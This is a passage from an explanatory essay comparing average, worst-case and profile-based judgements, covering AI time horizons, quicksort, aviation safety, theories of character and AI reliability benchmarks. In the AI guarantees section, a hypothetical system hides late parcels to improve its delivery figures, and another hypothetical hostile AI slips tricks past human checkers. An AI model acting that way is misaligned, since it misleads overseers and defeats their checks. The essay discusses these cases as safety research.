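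A programmer who can easily check the work, and can do the task herself if the model fails, may find the 50% figure useful. On tasks near that length, she has an even chance of saving most of a day's work or more. Someone who passes the results on unchecked needs at least the 80% figure, and even that may not be enough. If a project has ten tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%.

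METR's 50% and 80% time horizons do not show how long a task a model can do 99% of the time. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve to 99% is unreliable, since it gives a horizon of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and about nine seconds for Opus 4.6, although Opus is newer and has the longer horizon at both 50% and 80%. The curve is more likely to be wrong at that end than Opus is to be worse at very short tasks.

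Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible function. They found that METR's curve fits badly between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. A small change in the success rate can therefore greatly change a horizon in this range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes. They recommend looking at the whole curve of success against task length, which they consider a more complete summary than the 50% point.

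The 50% figures are uncertain too. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the latest models have nearly saturated the benchmark, so few of its tasks are still too hard for them. She adds that the benchmark has far fewer very long tasks than shorter ones, which makes the estimates noisier. The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in them the size of the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is much more certain, changing by less than 10%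 in every version of that analysis.

METR's 50% horizon is a model's typical result under nearly ideal conditions. Before a full test, METR tries out the model on a small set of tasks, chooses suitable software to run it with and fixes spurious failures. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success. A company that gives the same model vague instructions should expect worse results.

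Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous. Using data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies, he finds that the 26.7 hours he reconstructs for the best models at the start of September is 133 times OpenAI's 80% horizon and 177 times Google's. The companies' horizons are therefore about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

The 26.7 hours is probably much too high, however. Naam derived it from a different index of AI ability, and it is almost as long as the 27 hours that METR measured in November for only 50% success. If the 80% horizon were two to five hours instead, the benchmark figure would still be about 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A manager deciding which jobs to hand over unchecked would do better to start from OpenAI's figure.

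## The case for the worst act

The average and typical acts depend on which inputs occur and how often, but a limit on the worst possible act does not. If engineers prove that an airbag's sensor always responds within 10 milliseconds and its controller within 20, the two together respond within 30 milliseconds in every crash, including untested kinds. The engineers don't need to know how common each kind is, or whether the crashes that slow the sensor also slow the controller. Their proof must cover the worst possible act, though, and not just the worst one seen in tests.

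### A limit that holds for every input

According to Roughgarden, one benefit of such guarantees is that users need not work out which inputs matter in their own work. This is especially valuable for general-purpose software. The programmers who write a programming language's sorting routine, for example, cannot know what other people will sort with it.

Quicksort is one of the most widely used sorting methods. It picks one item from the list as the pivot, compares the others with it, and moves smaller items before the pivot and larger ones after it. It then repeats this within each of the two groups until no group has more than one item.

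If the list is in random order, the pivot is equally likely to end up in any position. The average number of comparisons for n items, C(n), is then the cost of dividing the list, about n + 1 comparisons, plus the average cost of sorting the two groups:

C(n) = (n + 1) + (2 / n) × (C(0) + C(1) + … + C(n − 1))

Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Quicksort*, derive an approximate solution of 2n ln n, which is about 28 million comparisons for a million items.

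The worst case takes far more comparisons. Suppose the program always takes the first item as the pivot, and the list is already in order. The pivot is then the smallest item, so dividing the list leaves one group of n − 1 items and one empty group. The same happens at every later step, so the total number of comparisons is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1) / 2. For a million items this is about 500 billion, or 18,000 times the average. At Sedgewick and Wayne's figure of 100 million comparisons a second for a home computer, the sort would take nearly an hour and a half instead of just over a quarter of a second.

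Anyone who knows the pivot rule can supply such a list, and people also do so by accident. In 1991 Allan Wilks and Rick Becker found that a sort that should have taken a few minutes was running for hours and would have taken weeks. The values in their list rose and then fell. In their tests, each doubling of the list roughly quadrupled the time, from 6 seconds to 22 to 85. Their colleagues Jon Bentley and Douglas McIlroy looked at a dozen Unix software libraries and found that every sorting routine based on quicksort could easily become this slow.

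One remedy is to shuffle the list first. With a shuffled list, Sedgewick and Wayne consider the worst case less likely than lightning striking the computer during the sort. But according to the blog post *Killing Quicksort* (research!rsc, 2008), most versions of quicksort made no random choices, so their speed depended on whether the list happened to be random enough.

*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) shows that shuffling also fails against an opponent who can interfere during the sort. The standard C version of quicksort never reads the items itself, but calls a function supplied by the user to compare two of them. McIlroy wrote a comparison function that assigns most of the items' values during the sort. Soon after quicksort chooses a pivot, the function gives it a value below nearly all the items whose values are not yet set, so almost every item lands on the same side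 of the pivot. Choosing the pivot at random doesn't help, because the function sets the values after the choice is made.

*antiqsort.c*, a test file in the OpenBSD operating system, lists the results of this attack on 4,096 items. Quicksort with a random pivot made 8,388,649 comparisons, more than 120 times the average of about 68,000 that the formula gives. Heapsort, a sorting method with a much lower worst case, made 48,233.

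A guarantee can make sorting slower. Mergesort, another sorting method, never makes more than about 20 million comparisons on a million items, which is fewer than quicksort makes on average. Sedgewick and Wayne nevertheless describe quicksort as faster in practice, because it moves the data less. A scientist who sorts her own measurements may reasonably choose quicksort, while a website that sorts lists from strangers has good reason to accept slower sorting in exchange for the guarantee. Introsort is a compromise that starts as quicksort and switches to heapsort if the groups are too uneven. It made 151,580 comparisons under McIlroy's attack.

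### Failures that must almost never happen

Every airliner has the same worst possible act, a crash that kills everyone aboard. Regulators cannot make crashes impossible, so they limit how often the failures that cause them may occur. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical effects | Highest permitted frequency per flight hour |
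|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure dates from the development of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion hours.

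A failure rate that would be excellent for most machines is intolerable in an aircraft. If each of the 100 failures occurred once in a million flight hours, an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would crash about once every three years.

Even a limit of one in a billion per flight hour allows the failure to happen. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time. If there were 100 such kinds of failure, all at the limit, we would expect nine crashes. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate, and it considers the safety that manufacturers have achieved in service acceptable. It also does not accept a calculated rate on its own if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Test flights alone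 are not enough to measure a rate this low.

Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation behind the guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight and design the aircraft to survive it. The FAA makes exceptions only where a failure is physically implausible or could be catastrophic only in extremely rare conditions. The FAA applies this worst-case reasoning to single failures, but judges combinations of failures by their expected frequency.

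Backups make very low failure rates possible. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This calculation does not hold if both units contain the same fault, as they did on Ariane 5. It is also too optimistic if the backup broke weeks ago and nobody noticed. The 2024 regulation sets new limits on that risk.

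### Acts that nothing makes up for

An average lets good acts offset bad ones. A doctor who has saved 500 patients and murdered one has an excellent average, but few people would say the rescues cancel the murder. The victim gets nothing from them. A defender of the average can give the murder a very large harm score, but must then say how many rescues would outweigh it, and many people think no number would.

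Barry argues in *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil* that the worst in a person can settle what kind of person they are. He holds that extremely vicious traits are enough to make someone evil, even if the person has some modest virtues. On Barry's reading, the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Eve Garrard hold instead that an evil person must consistently lack virtue. For Haybron, an evil person has no good side at all.

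Barry calls a vice extreme if it is intense, meaning that it strongly moves the person to act, and its object is very bad. A malicious person aims to harm people who don't deserve it, whereas a rude person aims only to offend them, so even a compulsively rude person is not evil.

Haybron's counterexample is Tony Soprano, the television gangster, who kills two men he has called his best friend but clearly loves his daughter. Haybron thinks Soprano isn't credibly evil, because decent people are sometimes disappointed in him, while nobody expects better of an evil person, and because he fits in fairly well with a family of basically good people. Barry replies that Soprano may be even worse because he could have acted better, and that his family is not especially good. Barry concludes only that Soprano might be evil, which is enough to stop the example from refuting his view.

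His best argument against Haybron is that almost nobody lacks every virtue, so hardly anyone would count as evil under Haybron's definition. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, helped some Jewish relatives to emigrate. People can also be virtuous in only one part of life, for example by being kind to fellow citizens but cruel to foreigners.

Barry also imagines a man as spiteful, malicious and cruel as anyone can be, who then becomes slightly more honest or patient. On Haybron's view the man is no longer evil, which Barry finds absurd. But any cut-off has a similar problem. On Barry's own view, a man whose malice falls just short of extreme becomes evil by growing slightly more malicious. Barry's cut-off is still easier to defend, because malice has more to do with evil than impatience does.

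Barry applies the same reasoning to saints, who need extreme virtue but can have ordinary faults. Martin Luther King, for example, was extraordinarily brave but unfaithful to his wife. This view has a problem if one person can have both extreme virtue and extreme vice. Someone with boundless compassion for his own people and boundless cruelty towards foreigners would apparently be both a saint and evil.

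Barry's thesis is about lasting traits, so a single terrible act does not make a person evil. Someone may do wrong and feel shame or remorse that an evil person would not feel. On Barry's account, a person can also be evil without doing serious harm often, or at all, if he is disposed to do it. How much one act reveals about that disposition is a separate question.

### Guarantees for AI systems

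In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that powerful AI systems need worst-case guarantees because a catastrophic failure could quickly do irreversible damage. Good average performance on training inputs would not be enough, since the system might fail on a new kind of input, or fail very rarely. He considered this difficulty one of the most likely reasons that making such systems safe might be impossible, but he saw some grounds for hope.

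Christiano is hopeful because he asks for less than perfection. In what he calls a benign failure, the system performs badly because it does not know how to handle a new situation. In a malign failure, it remains competent but uses its abilities for an aim that nobody intended. A warehouse system fails benignly if it jams the conveyor belt when an odd-shaped parcel arrives, and malignly if it hides late parcels to improve its delivery figures. Benign failures can kill people, as human incompetence can, but Christiano thought it neither possible nor necessary to rule them out entirely. Malign failures seemed to him less likely, and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

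The two can be hard to tell apart. A system that guesses people's preferences slightly wrongly, then searches very hard for the plan that best fits its guess, can end up working against them. Christiano hoped the distinction would be clearer for systems designed to accept correction.

He discussed several ways of looking for malign failures. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the first one fail, and the researchers train the first one on those inputs. But there may always be more failures to find. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 25th takes about a year and the 35th about a thousand years, and the inputs a system meets in the world are far more varied than those any search tries. Another method, verification, means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. This is extremely difficult for a complex system, and it first requires a precise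 definition of bad behaviour.

Researchers can also examine what happens inside the system. Christiano compared this to aliens who train humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans might seem reliably obedient from their behaviour alone. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they fear death and would escape at the first opportunity. He argued that a malign failure takes intelligence, which the system acquires only by doing well in training, so the parts responsible must do something on training inputs, where researchers can study them.

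A critic answered that none of this is a guarantee. Adversarial training would have to find every way the system could fail, and inspection might miss some or show them in a form that people cannot understand. The critic also thought Christiano was assuming that AI systems behave intelligently only on inputs like those in training. Christiano replied that he had claimed only that the intelligent parts of a system must be active in training. His reply answers the second objection but not the first, because researchers could look at the right part of a system and fail to recognise the danger. His argument gives reasons to keep looking for guarantees, but not to expect one soon.

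### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks people confuse several reasons for planning around the worst case. The distinctions matter because each reason calls for a different reply when somebody objects that a danger is far-fetched.

A weakness's obscurity gives little protection if an intelligent opponent is looking for it. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking a hostile AI's plans for hidden tricks. The AI would probably find one that they miss. The situation is different if there is no opponent and most of the available options just happen to be bad. He points out that if half of the systems a training process might produce were safe, and the process did not favour unsafe ones, it would have a one-half chance of producing a safe one.

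Cryptographers assume the worst because a code that works when someone is reading every message will also work when nobody is, which they know is the usual case. Many small risks can also add up. If a project could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of them happens is 63%. Shlegeris's list also includes over-optimism, since people tend to underestimate what will go wrong with their plans.

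His remaining reason is that effort does the most good when the chance of success is near 50%. Suppose that chance, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as people do more work. The benefit of a little more work is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the same effort achieves about 25 times as much in the 50% case. Optimists should therefore prepare for a worse situation than they expect, and pessimists for a better one. One critic replied that this holds only if the cases are equally neglected. If everybody else is working on the 50% case, one more person may achieve more elsewhere.

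The same critic, a machine-learning researcher, made the more basic objection that machine-learning problems are usually impossible to solve under worst-case assumptions, because no method makes good predictions in every conceivable world. Researchers have to choose which part of the problem to treat as hostile, and the choice often makes their task much harder. Another participant answered that some goals are still sensible in the worst case, such as building a robot that never deliberately murders its owner. Both points can be right, because a robot can refrain from murder without predicting everything.

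Worst cases also appeal to theorists because, as Roughgarden notes, they are often easier to analyse than averages. The option with the best worst case may be fairly easy to find, but it may still be unacceptable.

### What the worst act hides

Suppose two pharmacies have each given a patient a fatal dose. The first makes this mistake once in 10,000 prescriptions and the second once in 10 million. Their worst acts are identical, but a prescription from the first is a thousand times as likely to be fatal.

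The worst observed act also tends to be worse the longer the record is. If two surgeons each make a grave mistake in one operation in a thousand, the one who has done 100 operations has about a 10% chance of having made such a mistake, while the one who has done 5,000 has a chance of over 99%. A hospital that compared their worst acts would probably prefer the less experienced surgeon, although the two are equally reliable.

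A description of the worst act often also leaves out the input that led to it. If the first pharmacy's fatal mistakes all involve two drugs with similar names, keeping those drugs on different shelves might prevent most of the mistakes. If the mistakes are spread over every drug, the pharmacy needs a different remedy, such as having a second person check each prescription.

A system's worst act may be one that someone had to work hard to produce. McIlroy's specially constructed list and an already sorted list can both make quicksort extremely slow, but an office clerk will only ever submit the sorted one. Likewise, an AI model that tells anyone who asks how to make a poison is more dangerous than one that does so only after an expert has tried 10,000 prompts, even if their answers are identical.

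The worst act also doesn't show how the system performs the rest of the time, so it can be useless for choosing between systems. Roughgarden's example is a computer's cache, a small, fast memory that holds k blocks of data. When the cache is full, the computer must discard one block to make room for another. For any fixed rule about which block to discard, there is a sequence of requests in which every requested block is missing, although a rule with perfect foresight would miss at most one request in k.

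All fixed rules for choosing which block to discard from a cache are equally bad in the worst case. In practice, discarding the block unused for longest usually causes fewer misses than discarding the one that arrived first, because programs tend to request the same data again soon. Worst-case analysis can even rank the better system lower, as it does with the simplex method, which solves optimisation problems very quickly in practice.

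## The case for a profile instead of a single label

Two people can be equally aggressive on average and still need opposite handling. Suppose one bullies anyone he has power over but is friendly to his superiors, while the other is gentle with subordinates and rude to the boss. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) uses a similar example to argue that such patterns, if they last, are clues to what each person wants rather than measurement errors, and that an average discards them. An employer looking for someone to supervise trainees would need to know which pattern an applicant shows.

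A profile lists the expected harm h(x) separately for each kind of input. The receptionist's profile is one minute for a booking, two for a change, five for a bill and sixty for a caller in pain. If she moves to a surgery where these make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of calls, her average there should be 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.0 minutes. We couldn't calculate this from her old average of 2.9 minutes alone. The calculation assumes that she will treat each kind of call as she did before.

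### If-then patterns at a summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright looked for this kind of stability in children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe the study, which first appeared in 1994. Observers spent an average of 167 hours on each child over six weeks.

Earlier researchers had usually sorted situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. The camp researchers wanted divisions that mattered to the children, so they asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular campers. They noted the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features kept coming up: whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers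 settled on three unpleasant situations (a peer teased or threatened the child, an adult gave a warning, and an adult imposed a "time out" from the group's activity) and two pleasant ones (a peer made a friendly approach, and an adult gave praise).

Nearly every child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so that pattern doesn't distinguish one child from another. The researchers therefore scored each child against the others in the same situation, in standard deviations above or below the mean. Child 9 scored more than two standard deviations above the mean for verbal aggression after an adult's warning, but below the mean when a peer was friendly. Child 28's score was highest when a peer was friendly and not especially high after a warning.

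They then split the occasions into two sets, worked out each child's pattern in each set, and correlated the two patterns. If a child's ups and downs across situations were only noise, the correlations would average zero. They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. For verbal aggression, the correlation was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28.

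Mischel and Shoda call these "if … then …" patterns. For example, if an adult warns Child 9, then the child becomes verbally aggressive. Some of the patterns held even among the three unpleasant situations, where the mean correlation was .48 for verbal aggression and .45 for compliance, but only .08 for whining.

These figures show that the patterns exist, but not that they are strong. A correlation of .47 means that one half of the record accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other half, and each child's correlation came from only five points. The camp was also a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, who may have unusually marked patterns. In *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees*, only 3 of 22 chimpanzees had a behaviour profile that stayed consistent between 2013 and 2017. Those profiles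 covered a range of behaviours over four years, so the result is not directly comparable with the children's, but it is a reason to check that a profile is stable before relying on it.

Some evidence suggests that people have if-then patterns in mind when they call themselves consistent. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the data from Mischel and Peake's study of conscientiousness in college students. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest, but their if-then patterns had a stability of nearly .5, while the other students' patterns had almost none.

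The case for a profile is compatible with calculating averages. Mischel treats a person's average level and their pattern across situations as two real kinds of consistency. Epstein's method of averaging over many acts finds the average level but removes the pattern.

A profile can also explain why an average changed or stayed the same. Suppose other children tease a boy 20 times a week, and he lashes out five of those times. By the end of term they tease him only ten times a week, but he lashes out half the time. His weekly total is still five, though his surroundings have improved and his reactions have become worse. A later study by Jack Wright and others found that children whose surroundings and reactions had changed in opposite ways could show similar overall change. Anyone who judged a programme by the total alone would miss both changes.

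### People who are neither good nor bad

Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, goes much further than Mischel and argues that most people have no overall moral standing for a label to describe. He calls people fragmented if they do or would behave deplorably in many situations of many different kinds, and admirably in many others. A deplorable act is seriously blameworthy, so it must be wrong and have no adequate excuse. An admirable act is highly praiseworthy: it goes beyond duty and has no ulterior motive. His argument is short:

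1. Most people are fragmented.
2. A fragmented person is neither good, nor bad, nor intermediate.
3. Therefore most people are neither good, nor bad, nor intermediate.

Vranas calls such fragmented people "indeterminate", meaning that they have no correct place on a scale from good to bad, however much we know about them.

The words "or would" mean that a fragmented person may never have done anything deplorable. Vranas imagines a man who never goes to bars because he knows he would get into fights and start shooting people. Vranas denies that this man is good, even though his record may be spotless.

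The second premise depends on how character judgements work, and Vranas distinguishes three conceptions of them. On an averaging conception, character is like a student's grade average, so enough admirable conduct can outweigh deplorable conduct. On an impurity conception, deplorable conduct in many situations makes a person bad, whatever else they do. On a consistency conception, which Vranas prefers, a person who behaves deplorably in many situations is not good, but if they also behave admirably in many situations, they are not bad either.

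| Conception | Can someone who acts deplorably in many situations be good? | Can someone who acts admirably in many situations be bad? | Verdict on a fragmented person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Yes | Yes | Good, bad or intermediate, depending on the balance |
| Impurity | No | Yes | Bad |
| Consistency | No | No | Indeterminate |

All three have awkward results. Under averaging, a man can be good even if he commits atrocities in many situations, provided he does enough good in others. Under the impurity view, someone who commits many barely deplorable offences is bad, even if that person acts heroically far more often. The consistency view implies that a dictator who murders millions is not bad if he behaves admirably in many varied situations.

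Vranas admits that this last result is counterintuitive. He replies that the dictator may be much more bad than good without being bad, just as someone who is a genius at a few things and hopeless at many others is not simply an idiot. His fallback is to accept that extremely deplorable conduct in many situations always makes a person bad, which is close to Barry's view of extreme vice. The fallback is easier to believe than his original position, and it would leave his conclusion about most people intact, since few people behave like the dictator.

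Vranas argues that a fragmented person is not intermediate. He compares such a person to a lake with very many hot areas and very many cold ones. Unlike a mixture of hot and cold water, which is lukewarm, the lake has no overall temperature, he writes, not even a mild one. Likewise, a student essay with brilliant ideas and terrible reasoning is not middling, though a teacher who has to grade it may give it a middling grade.

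A lake with hot and cold areas is not mild, but it does have an average temperature. An engineer calculating how much heat the lake holds needs that average, while a swimmer needs a map of the hot and cold areas. People who judge character are usually more like the swimmer, because they will deal with a person in particular situations, not in all of them at once.

Vranas's proposal resembles such a map. He recommends "local evaluations", which judge people only within a fairly narrow range of situations, for example as good insofar as they are regularly nice to their colleagues. Calling someone "a good spouse" is too broad, since it implies that they would still behave well if, say, their partner became disabled. He thinks local evaluations would also change how people act, because someone who cannot predict how they would respond to a new temptation has a reason to avoid it instead of trusting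 their good character.

### The evidence that people are fragmented

Vranas's main evidence of deplorable behaviour comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that he was studying the effect of punishment on learning. Each volunteer had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The man was an actor and received no shocks. He complained about his heart, demanded to be let out, screamed, and after 330 volts fell silent. If a volunteer objected, the experimenter told him to continue, and ended the session only after four such prompts had failed.

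Of 40 volunteers, 80% went to at least 225 volts, half the maximum, and 65% went to the full 450. Vranas counts participants as behaving deplorably if they reached 225 volts while believing that the shocks were real. About 80% of participants said in a follow-up questionnaire that they had believed this, so he multiplies 80% by 80% and estimates that 64% behaved deplorably.

The multiplication assumes that believers and doubters were equally obedient. Gina Perry and colleagues later analysed Milgram's unpublished records and found that people who were convinced the shocks were real tended to be less obedient. Correcting for this can only make a small difference at Vranas's halfway mark, because if 80% obeyed and 80% believed, at least 60% did both. It matters more for the volunteers who went to 450 volts, because the guaranteed overlap between 65% and 80% is only 45%.

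Some critics excuse the volunteers for trusting the experimenter. Vranas replies that they might reasonably have trusted him to have a scientific purpose, but that such a purpose does not make torture right. The volunteers also had an obvious point to stop at 150 volts, when the man withdrew his consent. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the experiment up to that point, and 70% of his participants were ready to go on. Milgram's basic finding is therefore fairly secure, but it is less clear how much the volunteers deserve blame.

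Vranas takes his examples of admirable behaviour from staged thefts. In a 1975 study by Thomas Moriarty, a woman on a beach asked someone nearby to watch her things and walked off. A few minutes later, a man picked up her radio and hurried away. All ten people who had agreed to watch her things ran after and stopped him. So did all eight in a similar experiment with a suitcase in a New York cafeteria. In a larger study in a university corridor, 133 of 176 people (76%) intervened.

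Vranas considers this admirable because the participants risked a fight when they could have just followed the thief and shouted. He concedes the danger may not have been severe. Keeping a promise to watch a stranger's radio, even bravely, does seem to matter less than giving a screaming man hundreds of volts. His other example is stronger. Students at Florida State University saw a technician apparently electrocuted, and most of those who helped pulled him away from the live equipment instead of only reporting the accident.

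The thefts are better evidence for if-then patterns than for heroism. All 10 people who had promised to watch the woman's things on the beach stopped the thief, compared with 4 of the 36 whom she had asked only for a light. Calling these people helpful or unhelpful would leave out the small request that made most of the difference.

### The Stanford prison study

Vranas's other main source for deplorable behaviour is the study that Philip Zimbardo and colleagues ran in a Stanford University basement in 1971. They randomly assigned 12 young men to be guards and 12 to be prisoners. By the researchers' account, the guards insulted the prisoners, made them clean toilets with their bare hands, and withheld sleep and food, which they treated as privileges. Vranas counts every guard as having behaved deplorably because Zimbardo wrote that each of them was abusive at some time. The researchers also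 described about a third of the guards as sadistic, others as tough but fair, and a few as doing small favours for the prisoners.

By 1975, two critics had suggested that the guards were acting as they thought the experimenters wanted. Vranas replied that the abuse grew worse after the prisoners stopped resisting and was worst at night, when the guards believed nobody was watching.

Later evidence has made that reply much less convincing. In 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier drew on the study's archives to report that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and had not told the guards that they too were subjects. He also found that the study had borrowed from a mock prison that Zimbardo's students had run a few months earlier, which Vranas had cited as separate support for the result.

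There are also doubts about whether other people would have done the same. Zimbardo had recruited volunteers by advertising a study of "prison life". In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two advertisements, one with those words and one without. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism, and lower on empathy. Vranas himself mentions a British study, with different procedures, in which the prisoners overcame the guards. The Stanford study can no longer support a claim about what most people would do.

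The loss matters to Vranas's argument because he draws conclusions about single people from separate experiments. He needs the same person to behave deplorably in some situations and admirably in others, but Milgram's volunteers and Moriarty's bathers were different people. He averages 64% from Milgram and 100% from Stanford, and supposes that an average of 82% of people would behave deplorably across a very long list of such situations. At least 82% of people must then behave deplorably in some of the situations, and more than 82% if those people sometimes behave better. Vranas guesses that they behave deplorably in 91% of the situations, halfway between 82% and 100%. The share of people who behave deplorably in some of the situations is then 82/91, or about 90%.

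The same reasoning for admirable behaviour starts from 69% and gives about 81%. Groups of 90% and 81% must overlap by at least 90 + 81 − 100 = 71%, so Vranas estimates that at least 71% of people are fragmented. Leaving out the Stanford study lowers the first group to 78% (64/82) and the overlap to 59%. Without his guesses about how often these people act deplorably or admirably, the guaranteed overlap is smaller still.

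| Evidence of deplorable behaviour | Minimum share fragmented, with Vranas's guesses | Minimum share fragmented, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram and Stanford | 71% | 51% |
| Milgram only | 59% | 33% |

With Milgram's results alone, the claim that most people are fragmented depends on a guess. All four figures also assume that psychologists could keep devising situations like Milgram's indefinitely and get similar results. Vranas has shown that fragmentation is probably common, but not that most people are fragmented.

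People can reasonably disagree about how much behaviour in a bizarre experiment reveals about character. Vranas asked 32 psychology students to suppose that their best friend would treat them very badly in some very unlikely situation, such as a plague or a strange experiment. Of the 32, 26 thought this was relevant to the friend's character, and about half of those 26 gave it more weight than the friend's admirable everyday behaviour. A profile can list both kinds of behaviour and let its users decide how to weigh them.

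### Reporting AI results item by item

People who test AI systems already have the data for a profile, because every test produces a result for each question or task, but they usually publish only the total. Burnell and colleagues, whose example of uneven face classification appeared earlier, called in 2023 for researchers to release the result for every test item. They cite a survey which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

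An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, but it missed some cancers that all six had found, and its developers could not easily explain why. A hospital that looked only at the totals might replace its radiologists with the system, but the case-by-case results suggest using both.

Such results can also show that a system succeeds for the wrong reason. Burnell and colleagues describe an image classifier that was excellent at recognising ships and horses. It relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source, so its accuracy would not have carried over to photographs without those cues.

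*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the same case and presents a working archive, OpenEval, which holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items, all in one format. Each entry records the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. These details matter because the same model can give different answers to the same question when two laboratories word it differently.

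A researcher can use the archive to look for questions that are faulty or do not test the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If a model's score rises from one year to the next, its answers to individual items may show whether it has improved or has seen the questions in training. Publishing the items makes such exposure more likely, since developers can train new models on them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* treats this as a manageable problem, and a smaller one than basing decisions on scores that nobody can check.

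### A profile of reliability

A single result for each item still does not show whether a failure would happen again, which was the difference between Systems A and B. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, five times per task. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, AI agents deal with simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

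Each model gets scores on twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness covers how well the model handles rephrased instructions, faulty tools and changes of format. Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules, such as those on refunds or checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

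One measure of consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = .36. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, although its average accuracy is also 80%.

With five runs per task, the formula tends to give scores that are too high. Chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are, which adds 4p(1 − p)/5 to the expected score for each task. The first agent would score about .49 on average instead of .36, and an agent that succeeded on a coin flip would score .20 instead of zero. More runs would shrink the error but cost more money.

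Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, up to mid-2026, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

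A single reliability score would have hidden how uneven the progress was. Recent models were much better at stating a realistic level of confidence, and they broke fewer rules. Most coped well with faulty tools, but many still did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. On GAIA, some of the newest models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a human would care more about that decline than about any of the gains.

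The study ran each benchmark with only one software framework around the models, and another might have given a different profile. An AI model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. The study also set the models' randomness to zero where possible, so the same models may be less consistent in ordinary use.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score, the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. But their combined safety score has the same weakness. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the mean severity of those violations, then subtract the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1, so an agent with grave violations on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and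 so does one with minor violations on 4%. Readers need the separate figures for frequency and severity to tell the two agents apart.

### When irrelevant details change the answer

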